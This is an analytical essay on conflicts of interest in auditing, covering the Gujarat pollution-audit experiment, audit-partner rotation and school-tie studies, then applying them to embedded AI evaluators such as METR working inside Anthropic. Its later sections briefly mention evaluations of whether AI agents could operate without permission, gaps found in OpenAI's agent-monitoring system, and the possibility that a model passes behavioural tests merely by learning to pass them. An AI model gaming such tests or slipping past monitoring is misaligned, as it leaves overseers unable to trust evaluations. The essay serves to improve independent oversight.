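Nelson's review cites several experiments in which more knowledgeable auditors did better on complex tasks. But someone can be good at finding the relevant rules and still favour the client when choosing between them. In a study by Marchant and colleagues, experienced tax preparers were more likely than students to rely on a poorly matched precedent when it supported the client. They may have learned from experience how to argue a client's case, which is part of a tax adviser's job but not an auditor's.

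Neither age nor years in the job made a difference to the bias in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, though most of those auditors were young, so the result is weak evidence about senior partners. Pacific Standard reports that the scores of Murrie's experts did not vary with experience either. These comparisons were all between professionals, so they don't show whether professionals as a group are less biased than other people, but they make it unlikely that a few more years of practice would remove the bias.

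Knowing their duty may not make people much less biased. Short told some participants about an expert witness's duty to the court, but they favoured the side that had supposedly hired them as much as the other participants did. The experiment had only 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

Professionals also seem poor at judging who is at risk of bias. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that experts knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard that experts in public service expected private practitioners to be biased, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. An audit firm that lets its partners decide when they need a second opinion may therefore miss many cases where one would help.

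## Does payment or familiarity do the damage in real audits?

In the laboratory, neither the form of an agent's pay nor a short chat with the client clearly changed how biased the agent's private judgements were. Real auditors have more at stake, since they may earn income from a client for years and work with the same finance director for just as long. Reformers need to know whether payment or familiarity does more damage. If payment does, someone other than the client should choose and pay the auditor, but if familiarity does, a new auditor could help even though the client still pays.

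The strongest field evidence on payment comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that made some auditors independent of the plants they audited.

### How plants bought their audits

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required the more polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. A plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, then send a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

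The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Low prices were further evidence of this. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200, and plants that reported a payment had paid about $480 on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about $800 for a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, so an auditor who took every required measurement would have lost money on a typical job.

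### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were due for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year the scheme set no penalty for inaccurate ones.

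In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee stayed the same.

Towards the end of that year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. They gave the auditors no warning and did not pass the results to the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

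### What the auditors had been reporting

The problem is clearest in the readings for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just within the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' repeat measurements. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

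The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. The table uses the researchers' estimates from the end of the second year.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Repeat measurements within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but it did not end false reporting. In the reformed system, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just within the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat measurements.

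Part of the gap in the old system could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, much as Phar-Mor knew which stores Coopers & Lybrand would visit, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But plants in the reformed system had the same opportunity and a better reason to use it. A temporary clean-up also wouldn't explain why so many readings landed just below the limit.

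Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest firms. The comparison that also accounts for the repeat measurements is weaker because it uses far fewer readings, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. A firm may also employ several teams, so it could have sent its more careful people to the plants where someone might check.

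Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings between plants. One of the measures was biochemical oxygen demand, which reflects how much oxygen wastewater removes from a river. On that measure, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191.

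Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and mainly from their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's behaviour, since plants just over the limit seldom faced closure or disconnection, while those at more than ten times the limit faced one of these in over 70 per cent of cases. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

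### Invented readings or sincere ones?

Duflo and colleagues relate their experiment to the psychological argument by citing the 1997 article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein and describing the reform as a test of whether an auditor's ties to a client are "impervious to changes in market structure that incentivize truthful reporting". The ties were not impervious, since the same audit firms reported very differently once they had nothing to gain from pleasing the plant and faced a fair chance of being checked. This is evidence against the view that incentives cannot affect bias.

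The Gujarat result counts less against Bazerman and his colleagues than it seems to, because the reform was close to what they had asked for. The plant could no longer choose, pay or dismiss the auditor, and the argument of their 1997 article implies that this would improve audits.

More fundamentally, the experiment provides little evidence about sincere bias. The low prices suggest that auditors often took no measurements, so they had no results to interpret selectively. An auditor who reports 140 for a chimney they never tested, because the limit is 150, knows that the number is invented. Even auditors who did take samples had little room for interpretation, because a laboratory result is either above the limit or below it. The auditor of the warehouse refit, by contrast, has to decide what counts as a repair.

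The auditors also lacked the close relationship that the psychologists worry about. They spent about three days a year at each plant and had to leave after three years. So the misreporting that the reform stopped was mostly deliberate, by people who had little reason to feel loyal to the client.

Bazerman and his colleagues suggested that intentional corruption is rare and unconscious bias common. In the Gujarat market, corruption was routine among certified professionals, and everyone involved knew about it. Financial auditing in the United States has richer firms, more lawsuits and a stronger regulator, so fabrication on the same scale is unlikely there. But the Gujarat results make it harder to assume that auditors are usually sincere when they give a client the answer it wants.

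### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep a higher fee or return part of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking.

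Random assignment also makes it harder to separate the effects of payment and familiarity. A plant in the reformed system often got an auditor it had never dealt with, so the reform removed any existing familiarity along with the client's control over the fee.

There is some weaker evidence about the individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when pay for accuracy began. The researchers knew of no other change at that moment, but they did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed.

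Pay for accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant, taking samples and analysing them cost an auditor about $520. An auditor who invented the readings would have saved that money and lost at most $350, the difference between the highest and lowest fees, so one who cared only about that year's income would still have cheated. Reported pollution was also already higher in the reformed system during the first year, when every auditor earned the same.

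Auditors may have feared that the regulator would strike them off or drop them from a well-paid scheme. In the condition for truthful reporting, repeat measurements would then have raised the probability of a penalty, while central payment reduced the value of pleasing the client. Or many auditors may have been willing to do honest work once the fee covered it. In the old system, an auditor who insisted on measuring had to charge more than competitors for a report that the plant would like less, so honest firms could lose business to dishonest ones without any auditor's judgement changing. Neither the psychologists nor the economists say much about this possibility, but it would also explain why a fixed, adequate fee helped.

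Checks may work even when the client pays. An audit firm reported more accurately at plants in the old system when the engineers had recently repeated its readings at such plants, even though the plants still chose and paid the firm. The researchers call this evidence tentative. They think auditors realised that someone might check those plants too.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel trial in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections of plants, from two a year to four. Plants inspected more often received more citations for breaking the rules but did not pollute significantly less. The preliminary estimate was a fall in pollution of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the effect of the audit reform, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the reform worked better.

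### Payment in financial markets

No one has run a similar experiment on company accounts, and the evidence there is mostly indirect. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor's fear of losing the client is realistic. But they acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

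Credit ratings offer a closer comparison, because some agencies charge the company they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had ratings from one agency of each kind. The two ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. Reynolds and Francis, by contrast, found that auditors were stricter with clients that mattered more to the local office. The two rating agencies presumably differ in more than who pays them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

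Consulting fees should be easier to study, since some companies buy a great deal of consulting from their auditor and others buy none, but the findings conflict. Moore and colleagues cite three studies, published between 2002 and 2004, that suggested high consulting fees had biased auditors, and six more from the same years to show how controversial that conclusion was. The disagreement is not surprising, because a company that buys a lot of consulting may be expanding or reorganising, which makes its accounts harder for any auditor to judge. The consulting may also teach the auditor something useful about the business. Any harm is apparently too small to show up reliably, but this doesn't show that the audit fee itself, which every client pays, is harmless.

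### A new partner's eyes and an old partner's knowledge

Duflo and colleagues note that an outside authority might have to assign financial auditors for longer than a year, because it takes time to learn a client's books. The main difficulty in studying familiarity is that auditors grow fond of a client over the same period in which they learn how its business works.

Suppose a company's draft accounts contain ten errors each year. A partner in their first year on the audit notices six and makes the company correct five. By the fifth year, the partner knows the business well enough to notice nine, but has come to trust the finance director and lets four go, so the company again corrects five. A researcher who counts the errors left in the published accounts will find that the partner's time with the client made no difference, even though familiarity has made the partner much more lenient.

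American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five consecutive years and stay away from that client for another five. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential PCAOB records to study these rotations. They covered 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The five-year rule forced 62 per cent of the 3,852 partner changes in that period.

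The researchers looked for signs of poor auditing, including unusual accruals, later corrections to the accounts and faults that PCAOB inspectors found. On average, audits did not get worse over a partner's five years, and a new partner did little to improve them. The study was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07 per cent of a company's assets, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

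Companies announced more corrections to their past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which supports the idea that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. The theory of escalation predicts something like this, but this result was the exception among many measures.

Records show that audit firms worked more hours in a new partner's first year and earned less for them. Over the following years the hours fell and the fees rose. At larger and more complex clients, the incoming partner often seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the change. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), describes these as costly efforts to limit disruption and avoid failed audits. Without them, audits might have become worse after a change of partner, so the finding of no difference partly reflects the firms'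 spending to prevent one.

The drop in fees was larger where audit firms faced more local competition. Gipper and colleagues think clients there can more credibly threaten to leave when the partner changes. If so, replacing the partner reduces familiarity just when commercial pressure is greatest, and a reform meant to reduce bias from familiarity could increase bias from payment.

Replacing the whole firm was more disruptive. In the first year after a switch, the new auditor was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, which could well be a benefit of fresh eyes. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit, which suggests that knowledge of the client was lost. However, some companies switch because they are already in trouble or want a more accommodating firm, so forcing every company to switch might have different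 effects.

Partners who leave an audit early create a similar problem. In the year before an unexplained early departure, clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts, and inspectors found more faults. Audit firms seem to remove some partners because their audits are going badly. A simple comparison of partners with short and long service would then link long service to better audits, even if familiarity did nothing to improve them.

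Earlier studies of partners disagree on whether longer service makes audits worse, better, or first better and then worse. The American records are more complete than most earlier data, but they cover only the first five years of a relationship. They cannot show what happens when a partner stays for 15 years, which the rule forbids. The rule may be one reason familiarity seems to do so little harm.

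### Changing partners in China

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found clearer benefits in China, where audits were better in the years immediately surrounding a compulsory change of partner. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These adjustments show what auditors did about errors, so they are more direct evidence than guesses based on the finished accounts.

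Any improvement before the partner changes cannot be due to the new partner's perspective. People who favour compulsory rotation describe a "peer review effect", in which the outgoing partner takes more care because a colleague is about to go through the files. This resembles the effect of accountability in the experiments that Kunda reviewed. It also suggests that a firm could gain part of the benefit of rotation by having an unfamiliar partner inspect the work every year, without losing the regular partner's knowledge.

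Familiarity may do more damage where legal sanctions are weak, which could help explain why the American and Chinese results differ. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2011. Audits improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, especially in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated, a new partner made no difference. American auditors face a serious risk of lawsuits, which may already prevent most of the leniency that a new partner would correct.

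Clients can sometimes undo the benefit of rotation by getting their old partner back. Chinese audit partners had to stay away from a former client for only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that clients whose auditors had required larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back, and that returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably. Some companies seem to have met a stricter auditor and waited for the friendlier one. A returning partner's better knowledge of the business might justify some of the lighter treatment, but it would not explain why companies with larger corrections were more likely to get that partner back.

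### Old classmates

Studying friendships that began before the audit avoids part of the difficulty with long service. An auditor who went to university with the finance director may feel close to the client on the first day, before learning anything about its accounts.

Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, identified Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as their client's executives. These auditors were more likely to give favourable opinions, especially when the client was in financial distress. Their clients recorded more accruals that depend on managers' judgement and were more likely to have to reduce their reported profits later. Investors reacted less to these companies' profit announcements, which suggests they found the figures less credible.

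When an auditor and an executive shared an education, the accounts needed more correction later than other accounts did. This is the most important finding here because it counts against the possibility that a shared education helps an auditor understand what an executive says and trust them for good reason. If it did, favourable opinions would be more accurate, and the accounts should have held up at least as well as others.

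It is harder to say whether these auditors were sincere. The connected auditors earned higher fees, and Guan and colleagues see evidence of social reciprocity, or returning favours. CUHK Business School's article about the research, *Guanxi and Auditing*, mentions both unconscious bias and collusion. (*Guanxi* is the Chinese term for personal connections that carry mutual obligations.) An auditor who trusts an old classmate too much and one who repays a favour would produce the same lenient opinions and later corrections. Because the connected auditors were also paid more, even this evidence doesn't fully separate the effects of payment and familiarity.

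The companies with connected auditors were also not chosen at random. An executive with something to hide may seek out an old classmate, in which case the weak accounts came before the connection. The association was smaller when the audit firm was large or based far from the client. CUHK Business School attributes this to larger firms' reputations and better methods, and to weaker bonds over a distance. The executive's choice of auditor could also explain it, because a company looking for a pliable friend would probably avoid large or distant firms.

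In a companion study, auditors with social ties to members of the client's audit committee were also more likely to issue a clean opinion, particularly if the member they knew chaired the committee. American rules require committee members to be independent of the company's managers, but a member who meets that requirement can still be too close to the auditor.

Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019. Companies whose executive directors had attended the same university as the auditor managed their reported profits more. Wang and colleagues conclude that these auditors are more willing to trust clients and less likely to challenge them. That is a reasonable guess about the auditors' thinking, but it cannot be confirmed from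 company accounts.

### Knowing a client without taking its side

If closeness to a client is harmful but years of service are not, at least for the first five years, familiarity may be the wrong thing to measure, because an auditor can know a client well without identifying with it.

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found similar results among 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. Surveys like these cannot establish whether auditors agree with clients because they identify with them, or come to identify with clients whose accounts gave them little reason to object.

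In Bamber and Iyer's survey, auditors who were more experienced or identified more strongly with their profession gave in to clients less often. But Bauer's thesis showed no such benefit from professional identity, and the experiments on auditors and forensic experts showed none from experience. Auditors' survey answers about themselves may be a poor guide to how they judge a case.

The kind of attachment also seems to matter. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguished identifying with a client, or feeling part of it, from being committed to it, and found that the two had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. A committed auditor may want the client to do well and think that bad news will help it, whereas an auditor who identifies with the client will hear the same news as personal criticism.

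Replacing a partner every five years removes their knowledge of the client as well as their attachment to it. An audit firm could instead keep the partner who knows the client in charge of gathering evidence, and have a second partner who has never met the client's executives decide the disputed items. In the warehouse case, the long-serving partner would be more likely to remember that the company had done similar work three years in a row, and the second partner would find it easier to call the work a repair. The second partner would still belong to a firm that wanted to keep the client, so this arrangement would not reduce any bias from the fee.

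## What the evidence implies for AI evaluators who work inside developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to let outsiders examine their models, data and safety practices. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside one of these developers or has deep access to its staff, models and documents. The developer is like an auditor's client, since it usually chooses the evaluator and knows far more than the readers of the evaluator's report.

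Evaluators differ from auditors in ways that could make bias weaker or stronger. The best-known evaluator takes no fee from the developers it examines. But developers mostly invite evaluators voluntarily, and evaluators have no standard like GAAP for how much risk is acceptable.

### Who pays, who grants access and who can redact

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says these companies have also given it access to models and free tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. It raises its money from donors, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

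From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

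In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reports that it freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

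In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, a closer arrangement than before. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The public may therefore learn the evaluators' conclusions but not the reasons for them.

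One employee of METR and one of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system it uses to watch its AI agents. In October 2026, METR published the gaps they found.

The consulting firm Accenture has a more familiar arrangement, because Anthropic pays it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture's evaluators will look for weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models, assess how the models behave and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When it announced the deal, Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

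Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be a tiny share of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The economists who defended the big audit firms in 1997 would conclude that Accenture has little reason to risk its reputation for one client. But the standing of the partner who runs the Anthropic account may depend on that account, much as Gregory Finerty's standing at Coopers depended on Phar-Mor. Accenture also needs good terms from Anthropic on software it uses every day. This resembles the consulting contracts that Bazerman and his colleagues wanted to ban, except that the evaluator buys from the client as well as selling to it.

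Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on fees from developers. But it still relies on their cooperation to test models before release.

### Does access work like a fee?

Anthropic does not pay METR, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. If an evaluator values continued access the way an auditor values a fee, it has the same reason to avoid offending the developer.

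METR has supplied the most direct evidence that evaluators' dependence on developers affects their work. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

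METR let any company withdraw silently before the company approved the release of its non-public information. It set "a relatively high bar" for deciding which redactions to dispute. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR still stands by its conclusions.

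The last of these decisions would be ordinary good editing if METR applied the same standard to flattering claims. Suppose a draft contains ten doubtful claims that flatter the company and ten that don't, and the evaluator cuts four of the flattering ones and eight of the unflattering ones. There is a good reason for every cut, but the report still ends up with six doubtful claims in the company's favour and only two against it.

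Letting companies withdraw from a comparison without disclosing it could mislead the public even if the evaluator were perfectly impartial. If six companies joined and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see a report on the four best and would not know that any had left. Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, because a developer that ranks last in public has a strong reason to improve.

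METR made these choices knowingly, so they are poor evidence of unconscious bias. They better fit the economists' account, in which an evaluator weighs the value of a relationship against what it could lose by softening a report. In the earlier condition for truthful reporting, V was the value of keeping a client. For METR, V is the value of continued access, and L is mostly the damage to its reputation if a soft report comes to light, because it has no equivalent of an auditor's licence to lose.

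Suppose an evaluator that lost access to one developer would also lose $5 million in donations for projects that depend on that access. A softened report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed in two years, and exposure would cost the evaluator $40 million in donations. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the expected loss from exposure is about $3.6 million, so an evaluator that cared only about funding would soften the report to keep its access. If the chance of exposure rose to 15 per cent, the expected loss would be $5.4 million, and the evaluator would do better financially by reporting honestly. Redaction lowers the expected loss by making a softened report harder to expose.

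In theory, a large audit firm stays honest partly because its other clients would leave if it sold favourable opinions. METR's donors and readers might leave if it softened its findings, but other developers probably wouldn't, and some might prefer an evaluator known for leniency. A developer that found METR too strict could also invite another evaluator instead, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

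Evaluators can justify leniency more easily than auditors can. An evaluator who softens a sentence to keep access may be able to warn the public about something much worse next year, while an auditor who softens an opinion to keep a client gains a fee. Because future access can be a sound reason for restraint, it is also a convincing rationalisation. If loyalty changes people's beliefs more than money does, as Moore and colleagues suggested, working without a fee might protect an evaluator's reports from bias more than it protects their beliefs.

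Refusing a fee probably gives evaluators only limited protection against bias, since buyers' and sellers' agents favoured their clients even when they could gain nothing by it. But those agents had an obvious side. METR writes reports about developers for the public, so its staff may feel that they work for the public. An experiment should also measure whether they still feel that way after months of working in a developer's offices.

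### Ambiguous thresholds

Motivated reasoning depends on ambiguity, and AI evaluation is more ambiguous than accounting. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing personal views, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on behavioural tests may simply have learned in training to do well on such tests.

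Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an example of this ambiguity. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

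Nobody had to lie here, since 1.97 is less than two. But a company that would rather be below a threshold has an obvious reason to prefer that wording, and a sympathetic reviewer would find nothing false to object to.

METR faced similar choices in its own analysis. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4.

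METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. An evaluator who wanted to report little acceleration could have made 1.4 the headline, and one who wanted to report a lot could have dismissed it. METR settled on about two and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising. Reporting such a wide range is honest, but readers still depend on the evaluator's choice of a central figure.

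Redaction makes that dependence worse. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. What people hope to find biases them most easily when evidence is this ambiguous, and readers cannot examine the redacted evidence themselves.

Before they see the data, evaluators could remove some of this freedom by publishing the calculation they will use and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. They could also use the question that worked in the experiments Kunda described. For example, they could ask whether the reasons for setting aside the figure of 1.4 would convince them if it had been 2.4. Neither step needs the developer's permission, although the first works only if evaluators know roughly what data they will receive.

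### Shared workplaces and careers

People who assess AI systems and people who build them often know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the METR employees who deal with the company had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

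Gyges concludes from this that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all, which goes further than the evidence on familiarity allows. A few minutes of friendly conversation had no clear effect on agents in the valuation experiments, and five years with the same client did not measurably harm American audits. But 15 minutes with a lawyer apparently shifted forensic experts' scores, and Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as their client's executives gave more favourable opinions that held up less well. An old friendship with someone at the developer therefore probably threatens an evaluator's judgement more than three months of working in its office.

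Careers create a more concrete interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the same conflict to review that person's work. The review is the more useful safeguard, since disclosure alone can leave readers unsure how much bias to correct for. But the colleague belonged to the same organisation and shared its interest in keeping access. Reviewers are also better at spotting errors in what someone wrote than at noticing questions they never asked.

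Bazerman and his colleagues proposed barring auditors from taking jobs with their clients for five years. A similar ban for AI evaluators would remove a strong reason to please a developer. It would also have much greater drawbacks than in accounting, because only a few companies build frontier models and they employ many of the people who understand those models best. Anthropic lists expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong, as the first thing evaluators need. A shorter ban that covered only the developer an evaluator had recently assessed might keep most of the benefit.

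Evaluators could also divide the work. The embedded team would gather the evidence and explain how the company operates, while colleagues who had never met the company's staff would decide the disputed points. An embedded evaluator might know that an impressive test result came from a model with unusual help, but the outside colleague would find it easier to write that the result proves little. This division would not help much if the colleague also feared losing access. It would also require the developer to let more people see its secrets.

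### A developer's displeasure now and diffuse harm later

An evaluator who writes a harsh finding may have to discuss it with the developer the next morning. If a softened finding contributes to an accident, the accident may happen years later and harm people nobody could have identified beforehand. Bazerman and his colleagues described the same conditions in auditing, where auditors can give less weight to delayed harm and to statistical victims.

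The pressures that make auditors lenient may be weaker for AI evaluators. People who join an evaluation organisation often do so because they worry about AI, and some expect the danger soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings as a sign that time was running out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Someone who thinks a disaster could come within two years and might kill their own family has little reason to treat it as remote. Evaluators may therefore be biased towards alarm, and so may donors who give because they fear AI. Unlike an auditor's private interests, which nearly always favour a clean report, an evaluator's could favour either a clean report or an alarming one.

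An evaluator's concern about catastrophe and the pressure to avoid displeasing the developer need not cancel out, because the concern is general, while the displeasure is over a particular sentence, chart or request for data. An evaluator might readily tell the public that AI is dangerous but still be reluctant to write that a named person's analysis was careless.

Developers can also influence a report without biasing the evaluators, by limiting what they examine. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Phar-Mor's auditors told the company which four stores they would visit. A developer that can cancel part of an assessment has more control than Phar-Mor had, because it can prevent an inspection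 altogether.

METR also sent the companies in its pilot a draft one week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits in response. This is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but companies are more likely to complain about mistakes that hurt them than about mistakes that flatter them. If a draft contains five errors of each kind, and the company reports four that hurt it and one that flatters it, correcting those five leaves one error that hurts the company and four that flatter it. An evaluator could offset this by sending the same draft to a critic who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

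### What published criticism can reveal

METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly while depending on it for access. In May 2026 it published a review concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). One weak point was a survey of staff about their use of Claude, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access that summer.

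METR was critical again in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said that the public wording understated the acceleration, just when its access had become most valuable. METR disclosed the redactions and admitted that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies.

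This record is good evidence that an evaluator who relies on a developer's goodwill can still be impartial about some things. It also makes crude, deliberate misreporting unlikely. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so in this case they seem to have changed their minds because of the evidence.

However, Anthropic may not have disliked the finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. An outside estimate that progress had doubled supports that argument and may also impress investors. Anthropic did have reason to dislike the criticism of its August wording.

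METR also agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low, which is probably the conclusion that matters most to a developer. METR may well have been right, but readers should not trust that conclusion more simply because criticism accompanies it. Auditors in an experiment by Bauer, Bucaro and Estep became more lenient about accounting after they had reported a weakness elsewhere, and evaluators might become more lenient in the same way after criticizing a developer.

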